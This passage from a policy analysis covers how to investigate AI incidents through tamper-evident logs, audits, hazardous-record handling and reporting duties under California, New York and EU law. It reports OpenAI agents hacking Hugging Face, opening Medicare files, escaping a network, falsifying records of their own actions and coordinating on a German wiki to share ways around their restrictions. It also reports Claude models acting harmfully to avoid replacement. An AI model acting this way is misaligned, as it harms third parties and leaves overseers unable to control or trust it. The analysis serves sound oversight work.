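| 3. Agent submits its answer (78) | 4678 gives 22 | 4778 gives 25 |

The third record is the same in both columns, but its hash has changed from 22 to 25. An investigator who knows that the last hash should be 22 can tell that somebody altered the log. With this toy function, a forger could find a different record with the same hash in seconds, so real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

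The method fails if the forger controls the whole log and can recalculate every hash. The company therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to an auditor or somebody else outside its control. If it does so every hour, a forger has at most an hour to change a record without being detected. The hash reveals practically nothing about the log's contents, so the company doesn't have to hand over any secrets.

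Such a log could have removed METR's doubt about the message board if the server had hashed each message on arrival and sent the hashes somewhere the agents could not reach. It would also be useful for decision memos, because a memo that a manager rewrote after an accident would no longer match the hash an outsider already held.

However, a tamper-evident log does not reveal a record that was false from the start. If the agent had contacted an outside server but the system had originally written code 46, the hashes would have been 65, 47 and 25. The outsider would have received 25, and every later check would have succeeded. METR saw no agent successfully edit an earlier entry in its transcript, so the altered records it found seem to be of this kind, and a hash chain would probably have missed all 96 cases.

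To catch a false record, an investigator has to compare it with a log from a separate system. If the transcript shows an agent only reading a local file while the network gateway recorded a connection to an outside server, one of the two records is wrong. The comparison is useful only if the agent cannot alter both, so the gateway should run on different computers with different passwords. If the investigator also suspects the staff, different people should control the two logs.

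### Evaluators inside the company

METR's team arrived nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, when responders had already begun to rebuild the affected systems. An evaluator working inside the company could ask for copies before the rebuilding starts. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit such embedded evaluators since the autumn of 2026. Embedded evaluators can also find faults in the monitoring before an accident, as METR and Redwood did in their later pilot review at OpenAI.

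Anthropic's rule against telling METR's embedded staff about model architectures limits how much those staff can rely on transcripts. If a new design lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, a transcript with no sign of a plan is weaker evidence that the model had none. Anthropic could reduce this problem without revealing the design by telling evaluators whether a new model's transcripts capture as much of its reasoning as the previous model's did.

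The known restrictions at OpenAI mainly concern publication. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only with OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof. Apollo can often check a claim about an agent against the logs, but an employee's account of a meeting is harder to check, so the restriction matters most for evidence about managers. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the METR investigation, may also make staff more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

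### Yearly audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois' SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. This gives auditors a legal basis that embedded evaluators lack, since a company cannot decline the audit.

A yearly visit is too slow for investigating an escape, but auditors can use it to test the logs. They could pick 100 connections at random from the network records and look for each one in the agents' transcripts, much as METR did with the messages. If 20 were missing, the company would learn that its transcripts were unreliable before it needed them as evidence.

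The company may forbid auditors to copy or keep material, so an auditor who returns a year later may be unable to tell whether a file has changed. The company could solve this by letting the auditor keep a hash of the file, such as a 64-character SHA-256 hash. The law does not appear to require companies to allow this.

### How air-accident investigators control the evidence

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, leads the investigation. The airline must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and company records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Investigators can inspect and copy company records and issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers take part because they understand the aircraft, but the NTSB directs their work and writes the report. The NTSB can see trade secrets, though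 the law limits when it may publish them.

A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. That June, Boeing gave reporters information about the NTSB's investigation without permission, and the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information the investigation was producing. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company under investigation controlled what the investigators could see and publish.

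However, legal control over records does not help if they were never made or no longer exist. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators in March 2024 that Boeing could not find documents showing who had worked on the panel, and that new footage had overwritten the factory's security video. The cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the accident. Someone investigating an AI company with the same powers would still depend on what the company had logged beforehand and how soon someone stopped the logs from being deleted.

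An AI version of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) would also need expensive equipment and unusual skills. For its analysis, METR used up to 400 million tokens a minute on OpenAI's computers, and nine OpenAI researchers answered METR's questions in some depth. A public agency would have to buy these resources or borrow them from the company under investigation. Borrowing need not give the company control of the inquiry, since the NTSB relies on manufacturers' engineers and still controls its own investigations.

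Companies could adopt part of this arrangement by contract before the next accident. The contract could give an outside investigator the right to choose the period to examine, receive copies before the clean-up and interview the staff who made the decisions. A neutral reviewer could settle disputes over redactions. METR had to negotiate its terms in late July, when OpenAI already knew that its agents had carried out the attack and could choose which questions to leave out.

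## Records that are dangerous in themselves

An investigator would usually want a company to keep every record of a dangerous experiment. But a file proving that a model could help someone make a biological weapon may contain the instructions the model gave, and anyone who steals the file could use it to repeat the work. Deleting the file removes that danger but also destroys the best evidence of what the company did.

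### The 40,000 toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. The organisers of a 2021 Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked it to explain how people might misuse such software. The chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, took the company's program, which normally avoids toxic molecules, and had it look for them instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be even more poisonous.

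Some of the predictions are probably wrong, as Urbina told The Verge. Nobody made or tested the molecules, and according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers decided not to narrow the list by computer either. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, found their account "a little bit too alarmist". She explained in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that turning a molecule on a list into a weapon takes rare skill. An expert quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* thought new chemicals would be harder still to turn into weapons, because nobody has studied their properties.

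The researchers considered deleting the list, but Urbina encrypted it and kept it on a computer with no internet connection. In March 2022 they briefed officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council, who asked for the data. Ekins refused, and he also refused other scientists who asked. He told Radiolab he feared that chemists would work out which molecules were easiest to make.

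The company and two outside co-authors published a commentary on the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, leaving out details of the method. In his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the conference's organisers approved the text before submission and that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more than the authors had. The reviewers could see the omitted details, so a few outsiders were able to check the work without the journal publishing instructions for repeating it.

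In the commentary, the authors conceded that deleting the molecules would achieve little, because "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". This is convincing for a list that took six hours to produce, but much less so for laboratory results that took a skilled team three years, because a thief who could not find those results would have to repeat the work. The harder a record is to recreate, the more safety a company gains by destroying it, but the more evidence it may lose. An investigator could rerun a six-hour search to see what the software can do, although the new list would not show what the researchers saw at the time.

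The company's solution has an obvious weakness. In 2022 the list was on one employee's machine, and Ekins, the chief executive, alone decided who could see it. He may well have been right to refuse the White House, but outsiders cannot tell whether the file is still secure or still exists.

### What the CIA destroyed in 1973

MKUltra was a CIA research programme on drugs and behaviour control that ran from 1953 to 1964. Some of its researchers gave people drugs without their knowledge. Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the US Army, unwittingly took LSD at a CIA meeting in 1953. By the CIA's account, he jumped to his death from a hotel window about a week later.

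In January 1973 CIA staff destroyed most of the files on MKUltra. Sidney Gottlieb, head of the technical division responsible for the programme, gave the order, and Richard Helms, the agency's director, authorised it. Both were about to leave. An officer whom Gottlieb had told to destroy files gave his account in a memo, CIA's *Destruction of Documents in 1973* (1975). He recalled that a colleague showed him a list of the documents the colleague had destroyed, and that he joked that the list would have to be destroyed too. He also wrote that, according to Gottlieb, Helms had telephoned while clearing up for his successor and thought it a good time to destroy everything on drug research. His account of the call is second-hand, but another official also wrote that the order came from Helms.

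The CIA's internal inquiry, *Destruction of Drug and Toxin Related Files* (1975), found that the chief of the records centre had protested in writing on 2 February, two or three days after the files were destroyed. That June, Gottlieb's secretary destroyed a drawer of his papers on his orders, and the inquiry found no detailed description of them. The CIA also could not find some MKUltra material that staff had sent to its archives, or any record of its destruction.

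Seven boxes survived by accident because the division's budget section had sent them to the records centre in 1970 among its own papers, contrary to normal practice. Gottlieb's staff missed them in 1973, and so did CIA staff searching for Senate investigators in 1975. An employee answering freedom-of-information requests found them in 1977. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, described their contents to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that August, in a hearing published as *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). The boxes covered 149 subprojects and named 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions.

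However, the boxes held mostly vouchers and payment approvals, which explained little about the experiments. The CIA could not determine the purpose of three subprojects. It thought another 19 had probably tested drugs on volunteers, but could not rule out that some had also used people who did not know they were being drugged. The boxes contained no names of people who had unwittingly received drugs, so the government had only indirect clues for finding them. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that no one involved could remember the details.

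The destruction only partly explains why so few records survive. Turner said there were "few records to begin with", and the CIA's inspector general had reported in 1963 that staff kept no records of how they planned and approved the tests.

Nothing in the two memos suggests that Helms or Gottlieb wanted to keep hazardous information from thieves. But the danger of the files would have been a convenient excuse for destroying them, and an AI company's managers could use the same excuse if their files showed that they had ignored a warning. If a file might embarrass someone, the company therefore should not accept that person's claim that it is too dangerous to keep.

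An order to destroy records can also leave copies behind. South Africa's apartheid government began a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, in 1981. According to UNIDIR's *Project Coast*, a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, it operated outside ordinary political, military and financial controls. The South African History Archive's *CBWTRC Docs 1-45File 1 of 2* contains a letter authorising the destruction of the programme's documents. Yet the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported that Wouter Basson, who managed the programme, was arrested and four trunks of its documents were seized in January 1997. It is unclear whether the letter covered those papers. A company that deletes its official copy but misses one on a contractor's computer loses its own evidence and leaves the dangerous information unguarded.

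### Preserving model weights

A company cannot black out the dangerous parts of a model's weights as it can a dangerous paragraph in a memo. Investigators need the weights to rerun the model, but anyone who stole them could also run it.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model "deployed for significant internal use" from then on. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, staff will interview it about its development and use, and keep the transcript with the weights. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

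The company gave four reasons for reducing the harm from retiring models:

- In fictional tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less concerning if it handles it differently.
- Some users value a particular model even after a better one appears.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
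- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls its most speculative reason.

Only the argument about research comes close to addressing what an investigator needs. Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights doesn't give outsiders a right to test a preserved model. It also doesn't mention keeping the software and safeguards that ran with the model, which an investigator would need to reproduce an incident. Thezvi nevertheless called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs" in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*.

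Anthropic's commitment covers unreleased models that had "significant internal use", but does not define the term. A model that hundreds of staff used for three months before the company closed the programme would probably qualify, but one that five researchers trained to deceive and ran only in experiments probably would not. Anthropic does not mention such research models in the commitment, so it appears free to delete or keep them. It is unclear whether any other company has a rule for them. OpenAI encrypted and deactivated the research model that led the Hugging Face attack, but has not said how long it will keep the weights.

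Deliberately misaligned models should probably have a different rule from products. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make its past models publicly available again one day, but nobody should want that for a model built to deceive. Researchers may be able to retrain a small one easily from their notes, so they could delete the weights and lose little. A misaligned version of the company's best model would be harder to replace and more dangerous if it got out, so it is the best candidate for sealed storage.

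### Options between keeping and deleting

A company has at least five ways to deal with a hazardous record. The table assumes that the company carries out each one competently.

| Option | What a later review could check | What a thief would gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete everything | Only what people remember and what other organisations recorded | Nothing |
| Keep everything under tight security | Everything, if the company allows it | Everything, after one successful break-in |
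| Seal the record so that two parties must open it | Everything, if both agree | An unreadable file, unless the thief also gets both parts of the key |
| Deposit it with a government body | Everything, if that body keeps it and allows access | Everything, perhaps along with other companies' records |
| Destroy the hazardous part, but keep a description, a hash and the decision record | Who decided what, when and for what stated reason, but not whether staff judged the results correctly | A general idea of what worked |

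Two-party sealing encrypts the records and divides the key between the parties. Suppose the key is 5831. The company holds a random number, 2764, and an outside party holds 3177. Adding the numbers digit by digit and ignoring any tens gives 5831. Either number alone leaves all 10,000 possible keys equally likely. Real keys are far longer, so a thief could not try them all.

But the company could then block an investigation by refusing to use its part, and if either party lost its part, nobody could ever open the file. Established methods of dividing a key let any two of three holders open the file. If two of the holders are outside the company, they can open it without the company's consent. The risk of losing access also falls. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing their part over ten years, and the losses are independent. If both of two holders are needed, the chance of losing the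 file is 1 − 0.95^2, or 9.8%. If any two of three are enough, it is 3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95 + 0.05^3, or 0.7%. However, a thief has more ways to collect two parts. If each part also has a 5% chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets enough of them rises from 0.25% to 0.7%. That seems acceptable, since the thief still has to steal the file itself.

A government archive would outlive a bankrupt company and may have better guards. But governments are among the few organisations with the skill to turn a dangerous result into a weapon, which is a reason to sympathise with Ekins' refusal. MKUltra also shows that an official body may not keep records that embarrass it. A government body could more safely hold one part of a divided key than the whole file.

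A company that destroys only the hazardous part of a record can keep a hash of the deleted file, which will show whether any copy that turns up later is genuine. However, a hash can reveal the contents of a short or predictable file. If the deleted file contained only the name of one of 200 known organisms, a thief could hash all 200 names and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeping that number under seal. It should also hash each file separately, because a single hash for a whole folder cannot be used to check the remaining files once one has been destroyed.

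### A closed biology programme

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model on 1,000 questions about making biological weapons. Its experts mark 100 of the answers as dangerous and 900 as harmless, and the company closes the programme. It still has the answers, the experts' marks, the model's weights, decision memos and staff messages.

Deleting all of this would prevent theft, but nobody could later establish whether managers acted promptly or ignored the experts for two months. The memos, messages and dates are enough to establish this without the answers themselves. The company should keep those records in ordinary secure storage, after moving any hazardous passages to the sealed file.

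The answers are harder to give up because the experts may have marked them wrongly, or managers may have pressed them to be lenient. Before the company destroys any, an outside biosecurity specialist should re-mark a sample. If 45 of the 900 supposedly harmless answers, or 5%, are dangerous, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60). The specialist's report would preserve much of what an investigator would need to know. It would not help with a question that nobody had thought to ask, such as whether the model had deliberately given poor answers because it recognised the test.

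The company should seal most of the answers rather than destroy them. Destroying an answer makes sense only if it would save even a skilled biologist months of work, and only after the specialist has checked it and the lawyers have confirmed that no legal hold applies. The company should also keep the weights under seal for as long as anyone may need to repeat the tests. If the company sells a product built from the same model, deleting the research copy would reduce the danger only slightly, because a thief could steal the product's weights and try to remove its safeguards.

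### Who should approve the destruction

Sealing a file is reversible, so one safety or security officer should be able to order it at once. Permanently destroying a hazardous record needs at least the same three approvals as destroying other records of a halted programme: a lawyer, a safety researcher and somebody outside management's control. The outside specialist should also have to approve, because the other three may not be able to judge how dangerous the file is or whether a description could replace it. The programme's head should explain the request but have no vote. Gottlieb decided what happened to the evidence about his own division, and the official who objected most clearly did so too late.

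The company could give objectors time by announcing the planned destruction to its internal auditors and the board's safety committee, then waiting 30 days with the file under seal. If the four approvers still disagreed after that, the file would stay sealed.

Extra approvers need not increase the risk of a leak, because only the specialist needs to read the hazardous part and the other three can work from the description. A more serious concern is that some information may be too dangerous to keep even in sealed storage, so one approver who refuses to allow its destruction could expose the public to a theft. The company could let its board overrule a single refusal, but only if the specialist supports destruction and the directors record their reasons. If the file might show that the directors ignored a warning, an outside body such as a court or regulator should decide instead.

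## Reporting to authorities, and their power to order a halt

Frontier developers have to report some dangerous incidents to California and to the European Commission. The two definitions of a reportable incident differ so much that a developer may have to report an escape to the Commission but not to California. Neither authority has a clear power to stop a training run when it receives a report.

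### What a company must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

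Only the deception category covers an incident in which nobody has yet come to harm, so it is the most relevant to research.

Under the reporting section, which CounselStack reproduces, a developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but the developer does not have to attach logs or explain the cause.

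It is less clear when a company "discovers" an incident. If an on-call engineer's knowledge counts, the 15 days could run out before any executive hears of the problem.

Large developers send the same office a summary of internal risk every three months. These summaries may be the only regular information it receives about models that never reach customers. But a company that reports at the end of each quarter could find a danger in early July and not report it until late September.

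New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's definition of an incident but, according to the governor's office, gives companies only 72 hours to report one after determining that it has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

According to Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Commission published a standard form in November 2025. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

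The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other kinds of serious harm. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The company has to describe the chain of events, the cause and its response, which is far more than California law requires.

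On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The last column of the table gives the date a report would have been due under each definition, if the attack met it.

| Rule | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Due date for the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | 4 August |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 23 July, had the law been in force |
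| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days from awareness of the model's involvement | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 25 July |

The Commission could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026, so it is uncertain whether it could penalise a company for missing a deadline in July.

### Was a report due on the Hugging Face attack?

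California's law probably didn't require a report of the attack, although a cautious company would have filed one. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, so the attack could qualify only as deception of the developer. METR found some evidence of such deception, since some agents had falsified records of their own actions.

OpenAI could argue that the agents were mostly trying to fool the test's scoring software, which may not count as the developer's "controls or monitoring". It could also argue that the falsified records METR saw were small tests, so they may not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could reply that agents which falsify records, take over their developer's servers and attack another company have demonstrated such an increase. The exception for evaluations would not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI designed the test to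 elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff.

The deadline for reporting the deception could also be later than 4 August. METR's team found the altered records on its last visit, which ended on 16 August. If OpenAI learned of them only then, it would have had until 31 August.

The European case is stronger. A break-in by hundreds of agents is hard to call anything but a serious cybersecurity breach. It did not clearly cause serious harm to property, since Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's best objection is that the AI Act excludes research on models that are not yet on the market, since most of the agents used a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. But some used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, so the objection does not cover the whole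 attack.

OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, but a press statement is not a report to a regulator. Neither OpenAI nor California's emergency office appears to have said whether the company filed a report, and the Commission does not seem to have confirmed receiving one on this attack specifically. Outsiders cannot check whether a report was filed in California because these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the emergency office's first annual report, which will contain only anonymised and aggregated data.

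A report on an earlier event might have been more useful. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. If that had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, the first report would have been due on 10 July, a day before the agents began coordinating the break-in at Hugging Face. The Commission could hardly have reacted in a day, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down the chain of events, and might have learned from the 27 June responders that the agents were using a message board.

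### The Australian Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files and at least ten days after the company found out.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened the time between OpenAI's discovery of the access in August and its notice on 10 September. It would not have affected the earlier weeks when OpenAI did not know of the access, which better monitoring might have shortened. Under California's 15-day deadline, the notice would have been in time if OpenAI had discovered the access on or after 26 August. Under the code's five-day deadline, it would have been late for any discovery date in August.

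However, neither rule would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. SB 53 reports go to California, and AI Act reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU. These reporting duties also don't require a company to tell the victim. Australia's data-breach scheme requires the organisation that holds people's information to notify them. If the Medicare files contained personal details, the agency responsible could not begin notifying people until OpenAI contacted it or it noticed the access itself.

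California now cites the Australian websites among the incidents in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The attorney general's office also alleges unauthorised access to government databases containing sensitive health information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

### The German website

DseWiki is a publicly editable German-language site for programmers. In late August, four researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found that AI agents had been using it as a message board. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, as Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026) reports. The agents shared answers to test questions and ways around their restrictions, and some tried to exploit security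 flaws in the site.

The original Reuters report of 4 September, reproduced in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, describes the evidence linking the agents to OpenAI. About half had names suggesting a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also saw OpenAI employees visit the site repeatedly.

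Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said attempts to widen the company's investigation had met internal resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It also said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in its report on that attack. OpenAI added that a recent report had mentioned incidents of this kind, according to Khaleej Times' *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026).

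OpenAI's defence explains why DseWiki was missing from one report, but not why the company made no separate announcement. A general remark that agents had misused outside sites would not have alerted DseWiki's operators to check their own site. The claim about what officials knew relies on anonymous sources, though the employees' visits partly support it.

On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report on the German site but did not say when it arrived, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. If OpenAI officials knew of the incident at least two weeks before the Reuters story, a five-day deadline would have passed by 26 August, and a report prompted by the story would have been late.

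Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI may not have had to report at all. This view is plausible because the exclusion for research may apply here too, and unwanted edits to a wiki may not amount to serious harm or a serious breach. If it is right, the Commission heard about thousands of agents on a European website only because OpenAI chose to tell it.

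Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing loss-of-control incidents, promising to err towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". California alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public by mid-November, after telling investigators of more than 80. Some of the others may have been trivial or still under investigation, but the framework was supposed to cover uncertain cases too, so OpenAI should at least explain why it left out about two thirds.

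### Demands for documents

Since companies write their own incident reports, authorities have also asked for the underlying records. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. He wanted a timeline with exact times, the reasons for continuing the tests after earlier warnings, and an explanation of why the outside investigators had only limited access. He also requested records including source code, logs, internal communications and the agreements with those investigators (MeriTalk, 2026).

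A full answer from OpenAI could settle who gave the advice of 27 June and who approved the restart in July, but none appears to have become public by the end of November. In ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026), a company spokesperson responded to the inquiry by pointing to the investigation and detailed report that OpenAI had already published. In August, House members asked for internal incident logs by the 24th. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI supplied only some of them, on the 31st.

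A senator's letter is a request. Congress needs a subpoena to compel an answer, and Hawley does not seem to have issued one. His letter may still have protected evidence, because anyone who destroyed the records after receiving it would risk prosecution for obstructing a congressional inquiry.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has its own inquiry into AI companies. Little about the inquiry's scope is public, but the FTC can do more than send a letter. It can issue civil investigative demands for documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a federal court to enforce them. It can also order companies to file special reports on their practices without accusing them of wrongdoing.

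The FTC's main law prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that promised to monitor its experiments closely and did not would be a natural target. The agency has occasionally required companies to delete models. A 2021 settlement required the photo-storage firm Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures. A similar order against an AI laboratory would end a research programme, but it should allow for a sealed copy if investigators still need the weights.

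State attorneys general have gone further than Congress. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena later that month and sued on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of obstruction and alleges in the complaint that it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed technical and independent reports. Both could be true, since a company can publish a lot and still withhold the records an investigator requested.

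### What an authority can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives from developers. It may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review those reports. The researchers who found the DseWiki edits could have reported them this way. The reporting section does not let the office order a company to stop an experiment, repair a test environment or hand over logs.

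Legislators chose this approach deliberately. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 stressed that the shutdown provision was "a disclosure requirement only". The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down.

The legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws also think AI progress will probably outrun government action. On 4 September they asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their statement). They did not present the pact as a substitute for legislation.

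California's lawsuit uses older, general laws to seek remedies that SB 53 does not provide. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and engaging in unfair or fraudulent business practices. Press accounts of the complaint do not mention a claim under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to make its development and testing safe and to give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI objects that he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

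The court order would matter more than the fines. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. A court could instead count each misled consumer as a violation and reach a much larger figure.

An injunction could in principle require OpenAI to halt a class of experiments until it had fixed them. Such an order might address the failures California alleges in the escape on 20 September. The state alleges that OpenAI detected the agent within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule covered the alert, staff took about four times as long as the rule allows. A judge could make the rule legally binding, with penalties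 for breach. But a contested case may take years, and a judge with little technical expertise would have to supervise technical work.

The European Commission has had broader powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to Infobae.

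But these powers mainly cover products. The Commission can stop European customers from using a model, and the threat of losing the European market might persuade a company to pause related research. The Commission has no clear authority to halt a training run in California for a model the company has never sold in Europe.

Reports also arrive too late to stop the incident they describe. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, while the code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and California allows 15. Regulators can use a report mainly to decide whether the work should restart, and to enforce that decision they would need the power to keep it halted.

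### Amodei's proposal to block training

Dario Amodei has asked Congress to give government the power to order a halt. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In his essay of 30 November he proposed slowing development by "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would do the testing, and that evaluators would also work inside the companies.

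He also wants Congress to make the 60-to-90-day waiting period for new models compulsory and to let a qualified agency extend it.

A power to block training as well as releases closes a gap found throughout the present rules. The model that led the Hugging Face attack was never intended for sale, so a power limited to releases would not have covered it. But a block on training is harder to apply. An agency would have to know that the training run existed. Because a model acquires its abilities gradually, the agency would also have to test saved versions during the run or rely on the company's results.

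American regulators already halt research in medicine. Under 21 CFR 312.42, the FDA can place a "clinical hold" on a drug trial that would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, even if the drug is far from reaching the market. The FDA can give the order by telephone, and the sponsor must then stop the part of the trial it covers. The agency must send a written explanation within 30 days. Once the sponsor has responded to every problem, the FDA has 30 days to reply, and the halted work cannot resume until the agency agrees.

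In an AI version, the agency could respond to a serious incident, such as an agent breaking out of a company's network, by closing that type of experiment the same day. It would explain its reasons in writing and specify what the company had to fix. The company could still decide when to pause its own work, but would need the agency's agreement to restart after a hold. That rule would have applied in July 2026, when OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over a server.

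The United States has no agency that could do this well. Its testing body, which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). METR's six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing, so 25 investigations on that scale would use up the centre's annual budget, leaving nothing for salaries. The centre also has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

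### Capture, arbitrary orders and lost ground

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator is the weakest point of Amodei's plan. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to its own advantage.

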